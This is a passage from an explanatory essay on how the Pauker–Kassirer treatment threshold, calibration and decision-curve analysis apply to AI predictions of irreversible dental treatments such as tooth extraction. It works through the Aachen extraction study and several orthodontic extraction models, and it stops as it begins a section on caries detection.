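# Irreversible treatment decisions and the weight of AI error in medicine

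## What makes a treatment irreversible, and how a treatment threshold works

A patient goes to the dentist with an aching lower molar, and a program that analyses dental X-rays flags the tooth for removal. If the flag is wrong and the dentist pulls the tooth, the patient permanently loses a molar that might have lasted another thirty years. If the flag is right and the dentist leaves the tooth in, the infection may go on destroying the bone around the root, and that loss can also be permanent. The dentist has to decide how likely it must be that the flag is right before acting on it.

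Programs of this kind are clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Dentists do not yet use them much. In a Dental Defence Union survey of 242 people, only 11.3% used decision support such as AI-assisted radiography, and errors or inaccurate output were the most common worry (Smail, 2026, *More than half of dental professionals using AI despite concerns*). The Dental Defence Union is a British professional body. In the United States, *Dentists Use AI to Make Appointments More Efficient* (ADA Health Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 43.3% of dentists use AI for at least one task but avoid using it for clinical decisions. That survey covered 552 dentists in private practice, according to Dental Tribune's *Dentists turn to AI but hold back on treatment recommendations*.

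The same question comes up whenever software recommends an irreversible step, such as removing a prostate or withdrawing life support. Medicine has had a short formula for it since 1975. Most of the difficulty is in determining the formula's inputs, starting with what counts as "irreversible".

### Degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible decision is a clinical step whose main effect on the patient cannot be undone, or can be undone only in part and with great difficulty or expense. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a strict sense, even the loss of an afternoon of tennis, because time runs one way. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, sets that sense aside as trivial and asks whether anyone can still change a treatment's effects in the future. Pugh's subject is deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant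 electrodes whose current a doctor can later switch off. An effect is reversible in a weak sense if it will pass, but in what Pugh calls the "full-blooded" sense only if somebody also has some control over when it passes. A common cold is reversible only in the weak sense, because it goes away but nobody can control when.

A tablet for high blood pressure is near the easy end. The patient stops taking it, the drug wears off, and the patient decides when. (Some drugs do lasting damage before anyone thinks of stopping them, so this is true of most effects of most drugs, not all.)

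A filling can't be fully undone, because the dentist drills away some of the tooth to place it and the tooth doesn't grow back. Fillings also wear out, and replacing one tends to remove more of the tooth. *Reparative Dentistry* reports that replacements make up about half of general dentists' work, and describes cavities that get larger as dentists replace the filling. This sequence is called the "death spiral" because it can end with the loss of the tooth, as *Comparison of two clinical approaches based on visual criteria* explains.

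After that loss, the patient may get an implant, a titanium screw that carries an artificial crown. It restores much of what was lost, but it has drawbacks and doesn't last forever. *Next-generation dental implant surface modifications for osseointegration* gives a ten-year survival of 96.4% for modern implants, or a more realistic 93.2% after adjusting for studies at higher risk of bias. At twenty years the figure is 92%, or 78% once analysts fill in estimates for patients who dropped out of follow-up. That is still good for an artificial body part. *How far can we go?*, a meta-analysis of twenty-year results, compares implants with artificial hips, of which between 60.4% and 77.7% last that long. But patients with implants can develop peri-implantitis, an inflammation that destroys the bone around the screw. *The Decision Between Tooth Retention or Replacement with Implants* cites a median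 prevalence of 26% among patients who have had implants for five years or more.

Pugh compares amputation with the scar that even minor surgery leaves. Both are permanent, but nobody would give them equal weight. Pugh suggests that the difference lies in how much worse the patient's life goes afterwards, though defenders of patient autonomy might prefer to let the patient decide how much the loss matters. Death is the most extreme case, because nothing can substitute for what is lost and the patient can no longer reconsider.

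Whether a treatment is irreversible depends on how much of the patient's earlier state anyone can restore, not on how bad the lasting change is. For example, an extraction followed by a good implant may matter less to a patient than a clumsy filling in a front tooth.

### Two errors and how to count them

Bad advice can lead a clinician to a wrong action (treating a patient who did not need it) or a missed action (failing to treat a patient who did, or treating too late). Other sources usually call these commission and omission. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a study of AI advice to caregivers, counts as commission any inappropriate care that the advice adds or continues. By that definition, leaving a patient on a harmful drug is a wrong action, even if nobody changes the treatment.

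Sensitivity is the share of patients who need the treatment whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients who don't need it whom the program leaves unflagged. A dentist looking at a flagged tooth needs to know how likely it is that this tooth must be extracted, which neither measure gives directly. The relevant measure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have the condition. It depends heavily on how common the condition is among the patients the program examines.

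If 50 of 1,000 teeth need to come out, a program with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% will flag 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 that should stay. Only about a third of the 140 flagged teeth need removing, so a dentist who pulled every flagged tooth would remove about two good teeth for each bad one. In a clinic where half of the teeth are past saving, the share of flagged teeth that need removing (the positive predictive value) rises to 90% with the same program.

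*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts in-hospital death among neurological intensive care patients. When its developers tested it on outside data, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high-risk survived to leave hospital. The paper warns against using the high-risk cut-off to trigger any limit on treatment.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it puts at 80% turn out positive. A model can rank patients from low risk to high very well and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave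 the women in the same order, so its ranking score would stay at 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then get a probability below 1%, and a surgeon who believed it would advise against the operation she needs.

### Probabilities and recommendations

ADNEX produces a probability, whereas the dentist's program produced a recommendation. Somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn a probability into a recommendation. When that cut-off is built into the software, the clinician sees only whether the patient was above or below it.

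The choice is easy to make badly. A developer might pick whichever cut-off classifies the most patients correctly in the test data. That sounds neutral, but Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, point out that it assumes a wrong action and a missed action are equally bad, which in medicine they rarely are. They also show how much turns on it, by running ADNEX at several cut-offs:

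| Operate at or above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% |
| 31% (fewest errors in total) | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% |

Every row uses the same model. Moving from the first row to the third spares many women an unnecessary operation but misses ten more cancers in every hundred. A company that ships only the recommendation has chosen a row for the patient. Wynants and colleagues don't think that is always wrong, because in an emergency there may be no time to discuss a percentage, and ready-made risk groups help. They object to treating the cut-off as part of the model, because it is a judgement about how bad each kind of error is.

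### Deriving the treatment threshold

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out in 1975 where the cut-off ought to go. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which begins by giving each of four outcomes a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient:

- U1: the patient has the disease and gets the treatment
- U2: the patient doesn't have the disease and gets the treatment anyway
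- U3: the patient has the disease and goes untreated
- U4: the patient doesn't have the disease and goes untreated

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

Treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Don't treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Treating is the better choice when the first line is larger than the second. Collecting the terms gives

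p × (U1 − U3) > (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

The first bracket is what a patient who needs the treatment gains from it, after side effects. Call that B. The second is what a patient who doesn't need it loses by getting it. Call that H. Then p × B > (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

**treat when p > H / (H + B)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor is considering antibiotics. A healthy patient scores 10 without the drug and 9 with it, so H is 1. A sick patient scores 8 with the drug and 4 without it, so B is 4. The threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the doctor treats five patients who each have a 20% chance of being ill, on average one is ill and gains 4, while the other four lose 1 each, so the gains and losses cancel. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes the threshold as the probability at which a physician is indifferent between treating and not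 treating.

The formula explains why doctors are much more willing to act in some cases than in others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious spot on the lung. Malaria kills quickly, and clinicians may treat it even when it isn't very probable, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for the lung spot.

For ADNEX, Wynants and colleagues measure harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness: 95 if a cancer goes undetected, 15 if doctors find and treat it, and 5 if a woman with a benign tumour has surgery. So B is 80 (95 minus 15), H is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, about 6%. The 5 covers complications such as blood clots and bowel injury but not the permanent loss of an ovary, which could easily be the largest harm for a woman who wants children. Including that loss would raise the threshold,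 though the data don't show by how much. Van Calster and colleagues report that the thresholds clinicians from different countries would accept for the more extensive operation range from 5% to 40%. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and 40% means accepting up to three for every two.

Patients' thresholds also differ. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider patients deciding whether to stay on a blood thinner after a clot in a vein. The drug cuts the risk of another clot by 81.2% and adds a 4.8% risk of bleeding. A patient who minds a bleed as much as a clot should take it if the risk of a new clot is above 5.9%. For a patient who thinks a clot is 22 times worse than a bleed, the threshold is 0.3%.

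Pauker and Kassirer's p is the probability that the patient *has a disease now*, but the clot figures in that example are about an event that may happen later. When Djulbegovic and colleagues put those figures into the original formula, treating the next clot as the disease, the threshold came out at 83%, far above anything that guidelines recommend. The calculation had counted the clots twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. Many medical AI models also predict events, such as death or the loss of a tooth, and a clinician who compares such a score with a threshold for disease will get the wrong answer even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

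A better model may also leave the treatment decision unchanged. If the threshold is 20%, raising a patient's estimated probability from 60% to 75% doesn't change the decision, because both estimates are above the threshold. *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It* (Sengupta and Panda, 2026) gives this as a reason why gains in accuracy so often fail to help patients.

The formula is for simple situations. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list its assumptions, including that the patient either has one illness or doesn't and that there is one well-defined, effective treatment for it. The aching molar fits the second assumption badly, since the dentist could also try a root canal. They add that people understand probabilities poorly and have difficulty measuring utilities, and that the method is more easily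 accepted for whole populations than for individuals. Still, a dentist who would pull a tooth at one level of confidence but not at another has a threshold, even if nobody has calculated it, and writing down H and B at least lets the patient dispute the values.

### Testing before treating

The 1975 formula applies when the doctor has no way to learn more, but often another test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers that case by replacing the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower one, the testing threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two, because only there can its result change the decision. If a patient is almost certainly ill, even a negative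 result won't lower the probability enough to justify withholding treatment.

Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated treatment thresholds with and without the test for people with fever in rural Burkina Faso. They assumed, cautiously, that the drug kills one patient in 10,000. Untreated malaria there kills about 3.7% of the young children who have it and 0.14% of older patients. Without a test, the treatment threshold is therefore 0.3% for the children and 7.1% for the older group. In the rainy season, an older patient with fever has a 25.1% chance of malaria, so a nurse without a test should treat. The rapid test replaces the 7.1% threshold with a lower one of 3% and an upper one of 60.9%. Because 25.1% falls between them, a nurse who has the test should use it before deciding whether to treat. For a child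 under five, the chance of malaria is 63.1% and the upper threshold is only 3.2%, so the nurse should treat at once without testing.

A more accurate test pushes the two thresholds apart, and a risky or expensive one brings them together. When Bisoffi and colleagues included financial costs in the calculation, the €0.71 rapid test cost more than it was worth for older patients in the rainy season, so there was no longer a range of probabilities in which testing them was the best choice. In dentistry, a second X-ray from another angle costs little, so there is probably a wide range of probabilities in which the dentist should take one before extracting a tooth.

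### A larger harm or a different rule

A natural way to account for irreversibility is to make H larger. Losing a sound tooth for good is worse than a week of needless antibiotics, so it gets a higher number, and the rule stays the same. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, takes a similar approach. Its harm scale puts irreversible organ injury in the top grade, along with permanent disability and death, so permanence counts toward the severity of the harm.

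On this view the threshold does rise. In the antibiotics example, raising H from 1 to 6 raises the threshold from 20% to 60%. But if the untreated disease also does permanent damage, B can rise too, and if it goes from 4 to 24, the threshold is back at 20%. So an irreversible treatment doesn't always require more certain advice, because the threshold also depends on what happens to patients who go untreated.

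A larger H may not fully capture irreversibility. The formula compares treating now with not treating, on today's evidence, but many patients can wait, and keeping the choice open until more is known has its own value (option value). Pugh describes a man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulation made him manic. With the stimulation off, he was mentally competent but too disabled to live outside a nursing home. Because the doctors could switch it off, he was able to consider both lives while competent, and he chose the stimulation and a psychiatric ward. Surgery that destroys brain tissue would not have given him that opportunity. Pugh acknowledges that permanence can be good, since a lasting cure is better than one that depends on a device in the skull.

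Sunstein raises the possibility that some losses differ in kind from others without being infinitely bad. If that is true of losing a limb or a life, it is unclear what it would mean to add H to B. Sengupta and Panda argue that patients can usually say which outcome they fear more, but not by what factor. When the numbers are that rough, a small change in them can reverse the recommendation. Sengupta and Panda would have software estimate the probabilities and then choose by rules less sensitive to such changes, such as taking the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. Others would keep the numbers but give more weight to counterfactual harm (harm relative to what would have happened otherwise) than to missed benefit.

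A defender of the 1975 formula could plausibly answer some of this by lowering U2 if losing the chance to decide later is bad for the patient, and by adding waiting as a third option when it is possible. That may well work for the molar, but it is less obvious that it works when the patient is unconscious and the irreversible step is death. We need to use the cases to determine whether irreversibility only makes H larger or changes the rule itself.

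## Tooth extraction: when an X-ray score is enough to act on

A program like the one that flagged the aching molar exists as a research model. In *Insights into Predicting Tooth Extraction from Panoramic Dental Images*, Motmaen, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network that scores an image of a single tooth from 0 (keep it) to 1 (pull it). On their test images, the network did better than five dentists. They suggest that such software could help dentists monitor at-risk teeth and make fewer mistakes about which ones to extract. The study's figures also largely answer the separate question of whether a dentist should pull a tooth because of its score.

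### The Aachen study

The X-rays came from the oral surgery department of the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. All 1,184 patients had teeth extracted there and had panoramic X-rays (wide images that show both jaws) from before the treatment and from the six months after it. The researchers drew a box around each tooth in the earlier image and looked for that tooth in the later one. They labelled it "preserved" if it was still there and "extracted" if it was gone. This gave them 26,956 pictures of single teeth, 19.1% of them labelled "extracted".

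The researchers trained the network on about two-thirds of the patients and kept 191 patients, with 4,298 teeth, for the final test. No patient's teeth appeared in both groups. The network was ResNet50, a standard image classifier already trained on a large collection of general photographs. The researchers trained eight versions on the same teeth, each with a different crop, ranging from slightly tighter than the tooth to a wide border of bone and neighbouring teeth. A border of 2% of the X-ray's width and height worked best. Wider borders did slightly worse, probably because the network shrinks every picture to the same small size and loses detail.

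The five dentists ranged from one in the first year of practice to a specialist in oral surgery. They divided the test pictures among themselves and scored each tooth from 0 to 10 by how likely they were to recommend removing it.

| | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.901 | 0.749 | 80% | 84% | 56% |
| Dentists (average) | 0.797 | 0.589 | 67% | 80% | 46% |
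| Dentist B | 0.815 | 0.648 | 63% | 91% | 67% |

The network's result in this comparison is less impressive than it looks. The dentists saw only the cropped image, whereas in practice they would also examine the patient and see the rest of the mouth. The network had trained on 17,874 labelled teeth from the same department. Dentist B's recommendations to extract were also right more often than the network's (67% against 56%), though Dentist B missed more of the teeth that were extracted.

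### What the two headline scores measure

ROC-AUC measures how well the scores rank teeth. It is the chance that a randomly chosen extracted tooth has a higher score than a randomly chosen preserved one. That chance is about 90% for the network, compared with 50% for random scores.

PR-AUC is roughly the program's average positive predictive value (the share of flagged teeth that were extracted) across the range of cut-offs for a flag. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the extracted teeth, which raises sensitivity, but usually lowers the positive predictive value. Random scores would get a PR-AUC about equal to the share of teeth extracted, here around 0.2, so 0.749 is much better than chance.

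Both numbers average over every possible cut-off, including many that no dentist would use, but a dentist treating a patient needs just one. Neither number accounts for how bad it is to pull a good tooth or to leave a bad one. A dentist who would extract at a 20% probability and one who would insist on 90% would see the same 0.901 and 0.749, even though they should treat many of their patients differently.

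For the sensitivity and specificity in the table, the researchers used the single cut-off with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Like choosing the cut-off with the fewest errors, this involves a hidden judgement about harm. The index gives preserved and extracted teeth equal total weight, but the test set had 3,425 preserved teeth and only 873 extracted ones, so one missed extraction counts as much as about four needless ones. That weighting suits a dentist who would pull a tooth once the probability that it needs extraction reached about 20%, a treatment threshold few patients would want.

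The 56% also depends on where the patients came from. Every patient in the study was having at least one tooth extracted at a hospital surgery department. If one tooth in fifty on a general dentist's routine X-rays needed to come out, only about 10% of the flags would be right. Motmaen and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction rate reflects local patients and referrals, and they call external validation (testing the model on another institution's patients) an important step before clinical use.

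### Teeth that needed removal and teeth that dentists removed

The label "extracted" means that the tooth was missing from the later X-ray. It shows that someone removed the tooth, but not whether the removal was necessary.

The reasons for removal also varied. The extracted teeth included decayed teeth, teeth with gum disease, misplaced wisdom teeth, teeth from children who still had some baby teeth, and teeth removed for orthodontic treatment. Some reasons, such as a later jaw fracture that ran through the tooth, may not have been visible in the earlier X-ray. The network gets the same label for a decayed stump as for a healthy premolar removed from a crowded jaw.

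If an Aachen dentist pulled a tooth that could have lasted, the study counts a flag on that tooth as correct. Motmaen and colleagues cite earlier work that ranks incorrect extraction as the third most common cause of tooth loss among teeth damaged by gum disease, so the network's training data probably include some of the mistaken extractions that such software should prevent. The data also include missed extractions, because a hopeless tooth that a dentist left in place for another year is labeled "preserved".

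It is hard to say how much this matters. If one in ten of the teeth counted as correctly flagged was really savable, the true positive predictive value would be about 50% rather than 56%, though any hopeless teeth among the flags counted as false would push it back up. Most of the labels are probably right, because the dentists could examine the whole patient and some decisions, such as removing a rotten root fragment, don't need an expert panel. But the doubtful labels will be concentrated among the borderline teeth, where a dentist would want a second opinion.

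Better record-keeping wouldn't fully solve this. Once a tooth is out, nobody can observe how long it would have lasted, which is the evidence that would show the extraction was a mistake. With a reversible treatment, a doctor can sometimes stop and see whether the patient needed it.

The image border that improved the network's scores sometimes includes part of the next tooth. Motmaen and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that most influenced each score, and in some of them a leftover root from the neighbouring tooth contributed. A dentist who acted on such a score could pull a healthy tooth because the one beside it was decayed.

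### From a flag to an extraction

The example below assumes that the labels are perfect, so a flag is right whenever the tooth needs to come out. Its figures are illustrative and combine the Aachen results, rounded to a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, with the same 19.1% extraction rate and an invented judgement about harm.

Of 1,000 teeth, 191 need removing, and the program flags 153 of them. It also flags 121 of the 809 that could stay. So 153 of its 274 flags, or about 56%, are correct.

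Now suppose the harm of pulling a savable tooth is three times the benefit of pulling a doomed one. In the threshold formula, H is 3 and B is 1, so the treatment threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A 56% chance is below that, so the dentist shouldn't extract the tooth on the flag alone.

The flag is still worth having, because it raised the probability from 19% to 56%. The remaining question is how much more evidence the dentist needs, and the easiest way to work this out is with odds. A probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the finding occurs in teeth that need removing divided by how often it occurs in teeth that don't. Multiplying the odds before the finding by its likelihood ratio gives the odds after it:

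Odds before the flag: 0.191 / 0.809 = 0.24

Likelihood ratio of the flag: 0.80 / 0.15 = 5.3

Odds after the flag: 0.24 × 5.3 = 1.26, a probability of 56%

Likelihood ratio still needed to reach 75%: 3 / 1.26 = **2.4**

A finding that occurs in 72% of doomed teeth and 30% of savable ones would have that strength. It would be less than half as strong as the flag but would still bring the dentist to the threshold. If the dentist looked for the finding and it were absent, the probability that the tooth is doomed would drop to about a third, and the tooth should stay, at least for now.

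The second finding has to be independent of the network's flag, meaning that among teeth in the same condition, the finding is no more common in flagged teeth than in unflagged ones. Another look at the same X-ray will usually fail this test. If a dark patch around the root caused the high score, a dentist who notices the same patch learns very little that the score didn't already include. Motmaen and colleagues note that their network lacked information about pain, whether the tooth's nerve is alive, the course of the disease and the diagnosis. These are better candidates, though not fully independent, since a badly infected tooth is likely both to hurt and to look bad on an X-ray.

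The 3-to-1 ratio is the most disputable part of the example, and it varies between patients, so the same X-ray score can justify extraction in one and not in another. A bad tooth that stays in can cause severe pain, and Motmaen and colleagues note that it can also start a life-threatening abscess in the head and neck or a fatal infection of the heart. For a patient with a spreading infection, B might be as large as H or larger. The threshold is then 50% or lower, and the flag alone is enough to justify extraction. For a tooth without symptoms that a root canal could probably save, B is only the added benefit of extraction over the root canal, which may be close to nothing, and the threshold would be well above 75%.

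### Net benefit and the decision curve

Comparing one flag with one threshold is enough for a single tooth. A clinic deciding whether to use the program at all needs to know whether its good extractions outweigh its bad ones over many patients. Vickers and Elkin devised a method for this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It rests on net benefit, for which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give this formula:

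Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

The first product is the share of all teeth that the program rightly flags. The second is the share it wrongly flags, multiplied by w, the odds at the treatment threshold. Vickers and colleagues compare w to an exchange rate. A wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars has to convert one currency before working out the profit, and w converts wrong extractions into the currency of right ones. At a threshold of 75%, w is 3, so each wrong extraction cancels three right ones:

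0.80 × 0.191 − 0.15 × 0.809 × 3 = 0.153 − 0.364 = **−0.211**

Pulling no teeth has a net benefit of zero, and a dentist who acted on every flag would do worse than that. Per 1,000 teeth, the difference would equal the benefit of 211 needed extractions. Patients would be worse off even though the program had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 and outscored the dentists.

A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and compares the program with two simple policies, treating everybody and treating nobody. For the illustrative flag, it would run through these points, in needed extractions per 1,000 teeth:

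| Treatment threshold | Act on every flag | Pull every tooth | Pull none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 | 101 | 0 |
| 20% | 122 | −11 | 0 |
| 50% | 31 | −618 | 0 |
| 75% | −211 | −2,236 | 0 |

Acting on every flag is the best of the three policies for thresholds between about 5% and 56%. The upper limit is the flag's positive predictive value, because acting on every flag is better than doing nothing exactly when that value is above the threshold.

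Vickers and colleagues defend the curve against the objection that nobody knows the correct threshold for pulling a tooth, so the curve only makes a guess look scientific. They reply that a model can't guide a decision without a threshold, because a predicted risk of 40% is no use if nobody can say whether that is high or low. The analyst can also plot all the thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might hold instead of choosing one. If one policy is best across all of them, the disagreement doesn't matter. It does matter for extraction, because reasonable thresholds lie on both sides of 56%.

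But the negative result applies to the flag, not necessarily to the network. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* treats every positive on a yes-or-no test as a probability of 1 and every negative as 0, so the test's error rates stay the same at any threshold. A network that gives a score can do better, because a dentist with a 75% threshold can ignore every tooth that scores below 75%.

Motmaen and colleagues tried something similar, using cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7 to divide the teeth into three groups: keep, monitor and extract. Under this stricter rule, the network wrongly recommended extraction for 53 preserved teeth, compared with 131 for the dentists and roughly 540 for the network at its original cut-off. If one wrong extraction does as much harm as three correct ones do good, the rule does more good than harm as long as it identifies more than 159 of the 873 extracted teeth. It probably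 does, given how well the network ranks teeth.

So a high enough score may be enough by itself, particularly for severely damaged teeth, provided that the score is calibrated and someone justifies the cut-offs. The study's performance measures were about ranking and classification, which can't show whether 70% of the teeth with a score of 0.7 were actually extracted. The study gives 0.3 and 0.7 as example cut-offs, without deriving them from any harms. By the threshold formula, a cut-off of 0.7 implies that a needless extraction is about 2.3 times as bad as a needed one is good, which is defensible but a matter of opinion.

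The middle group is the more useful idea for an irreversible treatment, because monitoring a doubtful tooth keeps open the choice of whether to extract it. Waiting does little harm if the tooth is causing no problems but more if it is infected, so the middle group should be narrower for infected teeth. With waiting added as a third action, the 1975 approach seems to handle irreversibility quite well for a single tooth.

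### Healthy teeth removed to make room

Orthodontists often extract healthy teeth, commonly premolars (the teeth between the canines and the molars), to treat a jaw that is too crowded for its teeth to line up or front teeth that stick out too far. They then close the gaps with braces. Researchers have built many models to predict the decision to extract, often with higher accuracy figures than Aachen's.

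*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Orthodontic Extraction Treatment Planning* (2025), a meta-analysis led by SeyedMehdi Ziaei, pooled seven studies with 6,261 patients and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and there were signs that weaker results had gone unpublished. Models that work directly from images did best. Barros's report on the meta-analysis, *AI may predict orthodontic extractions*, gives specificities of 94% and 93% for the two leading families of image networks, compared with 72% for random forests, an older method that combines many simple decision trees.

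Individual studies report higher figures. In *Artificial neural network in orthodontic therapeutic extractions*, Rohith, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that their network, using measurements of the skull and teeth, matched the orthodontists' choice to extract or not in 92.38% of 105 test cases. They expanded 455 patients into 2,660 samples by raising or lowering two of the measured angles by one degree, and the network's accuracy at naming which teeth to extract then rose from 64.5% to 92.38%. But they describe the 105 test cases as part of those 2,660 samples, and they don't mention keeping a test patient's altered copies out of the training data. If copies did get in, the network was partly tested on near-duplicates of its training cases.

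Ahmad, Olczyk and colleagues (2025) reported a more modest result from Indiana University in *A Novel Multimodal Deep Image Analysis Model for Predicting Extraction/Non‐Extraction Decision*. They combined 3D scans of the mouth with side-view X-rays of the skull, and their best model was right for 77% of 124 test patients. A program that always answered "don't extract" would have been right for 69%, the share of patients whose plan involved no extraction. When the model recommended extraction, it was right 62% of the time.

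If 31% of patients have extractions, as at Indiana, the pooled figures from the meta-analysis imply a positive predictive value of about 76%. Although this is just above the 75% threshold from the earlier example, it doesn't show that the model meets that threshold, because "right" in these studies means that the model agreed with an orthodontist.

### What accuracy means when experts disagree

Whether a rotting molar can be saved is a matter of fact, even if the label is sometimes wrong. It is less clear that there is a right answer about extracting teeth from a crowded but healthy mouth. Some patients plainly need extractions and some plainly don't, but many could be treated with or without them, and the choice depends on how the patient's face should look, how long treatment should take and how the orthodontist trained.

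In *Machine Learning for the Diagnosis of Orthodontic Extractions* (Suhail, Upadhyay and Chhibber, 2020), five orthodontists independently reviewed the records of 287 patients and chose either no extraction or one of thirteen combinations of teeth to remove. Any two of them made the same first choice in only 65% to 71% of cases. When their second choices were also counted, agreement rose to between 93% and 98%. They seem to have mostly seen the same reasonable options but ranked them differently.

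Suhail and colleagues treat this agreement as a practical upper limit on a model's accuracy. The limit doesn't transfer directly to the 92% figures, since choosing among fourteen plans is harder than answering yes or no, but it does help explain how a model can score so well in a field where experts differ. Rohith and colleagues took their treatment plans from two orthodontists. A network can learn two people's habits very thoroughly, and a high score then shows that it predicts the plans those two orthodontists would choose.

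Alkadhi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Orthodontics*, describes a study in which Etemad and colleagues trained extraction models on one university's patients and tested them on another's. Accuracy fell by as much as 20%. The usual explanation is that the patients differed, which may be true, but the orthodontists differed too. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence model for crowding categorization and extraction diagnosis*, which describes a model that uses photographs of the teeth, lists the clinician's aesthetic standards and affiliated school among the influences on a treatment plan. If two schools would treat the same patient differently, a model that perfectly reproduces the first school's decisions will look inaccurate at the second, and more data from the first school won't help.

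A project at the University at Buffalo shows how different predicting a treatment decision can be from predicting the need for treatment. It studied adolescents who were born without certain premolars and still have the baby molars above the gap. The orthodontist can keep the baby tooth, or extract it and either close the space or save it for an implant. In *AI may help clinicians choose best path for patients missing permanent teeth*, Kaiser (2026) reports that the best model predicted the choice with 96.4% accuracy, using data from 100 patients, and that the patient's preference was one of its strongest predictors. The orthodontists were right to listen to their patients, but we learn little about the teeth when a model uses a patient's preference to predict a decision that followed it.

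Baxmann, Zsoldos and Kárpáti (2026) come to a similar view in the most recent review of the field, *Diagnostic factors influencing orthodontic extraction decision-making*, which covered 19 studies published up to July 2026. Seven of the eight studies of prediction models had a high risk of bias, and the models were generally not tested on outside patients. The models relied mainly on crowding, the facial profile and the position of the front teeth, as orthodontists do. Studies put borderline or clinically relevant crowding anywhere from about 4 to 10 millimetres of missing space, and no single figure consistently separated patients who had extractions from those who didn't. Baxmann and colleagues conclude that the reported accuracy mainly measures agreement with clinicians and can't establish whether an extraction was necessary.

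The formula can account for irreversibility easily enough, with a larger H for a healthy tooth. The difficulty is in estimating p, the probability that the patient needs the treatment, because these models instead give the probability that a particular group of orthodontists would choose it.

### Predicting what happens to the patient

The solution is to predict the results of each option and let the patient and orthodontist judge them. That requires good evidence about those results, which is scarce. *Extraction vs nonextraction orthodontic treatment* (2024), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the two approaches in smile attractiveness or in a standard score for final tooth alignment. It also found that treatment without extraction took less time.

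Taken at face value, this is a strong argument for caution. If extraction brings little benefit on average, B is close to zero, and the threshold for removing healthy teeth approaches 100%. Extracted premolars can't be put back, whereas an orthodontist who starts without extracting can usually still extract later, though treatment then takes longer.

However, orthodontists chose who got which treatment. If they chose well, the patients who needed the space had extractions, the others didn't, and both groups finished with similar smiles. Equal averages are what good selection would produce, so they can't show that a particular crowded patient would do just as well with every tooth left in. The Dental Elf (2023), a website that appraises dental research, adds that every study in the meta-analysis had a high risk of bias, and suggests that evidence this poor may help explain why the argument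 has gone on for so long. (Ahmad and colleagues trace it back to the early 1900s.)

Some researchers have started to build models around outcomes. *Automated Prognostic Evaluation of First Permanent Molar Extractions Using YOLOv8* deals with children whose first permanent molar may have to come out. If the dentist times the extraction well, the second molar can drift forward and close the gap. Two children's dentists used published results from earlier patients to draw up a table of how likely this is, based on how far the teeth have developed, the angle of the second molar, whether there is a wisdom tooth and which jaw the tooth is in. The software reads these features from a panoramic X-ray and looks up the likelihood in the table.

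A dentist can use that answer in the threshold formula because it predicts what will happen to the child, not what another dentist would do. But it covers only extraction, and the dentist also needs to know how long the molar would last if it stayed in. The children whose outcomes would be most informative about this had the tooth taken out, so those outcomes were never observed.

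## Fillings and root canals: how AI advice changes what dentists do

Models that predict extractions are mostly research projects, but dentists already use commercial software that marks likely disease on X-rays. In the ADA Health Policy Institute's survey, 22.8% of dentists used AI for imaging and diagnosis, while fewer than 5% used it for treatment recommendations. So the software usually marks a spot and the dentist chooses the treatment. A mark can help or harm a tooth only if it changes the dentist's choice, and we can't tell whether it does from the software's accuracy alone.

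### From a mark to a drilled tooth

Decay begins in the enamel, the hard outer layer, and spreads into the softer dentine underneath. If it goes deep enough, it reaches the pulp, which contains the nerve and blood vessels. When software marks a dark patch between two teeth, the dentist has to decide whether it is decay, how deep it goes and what to do about it.

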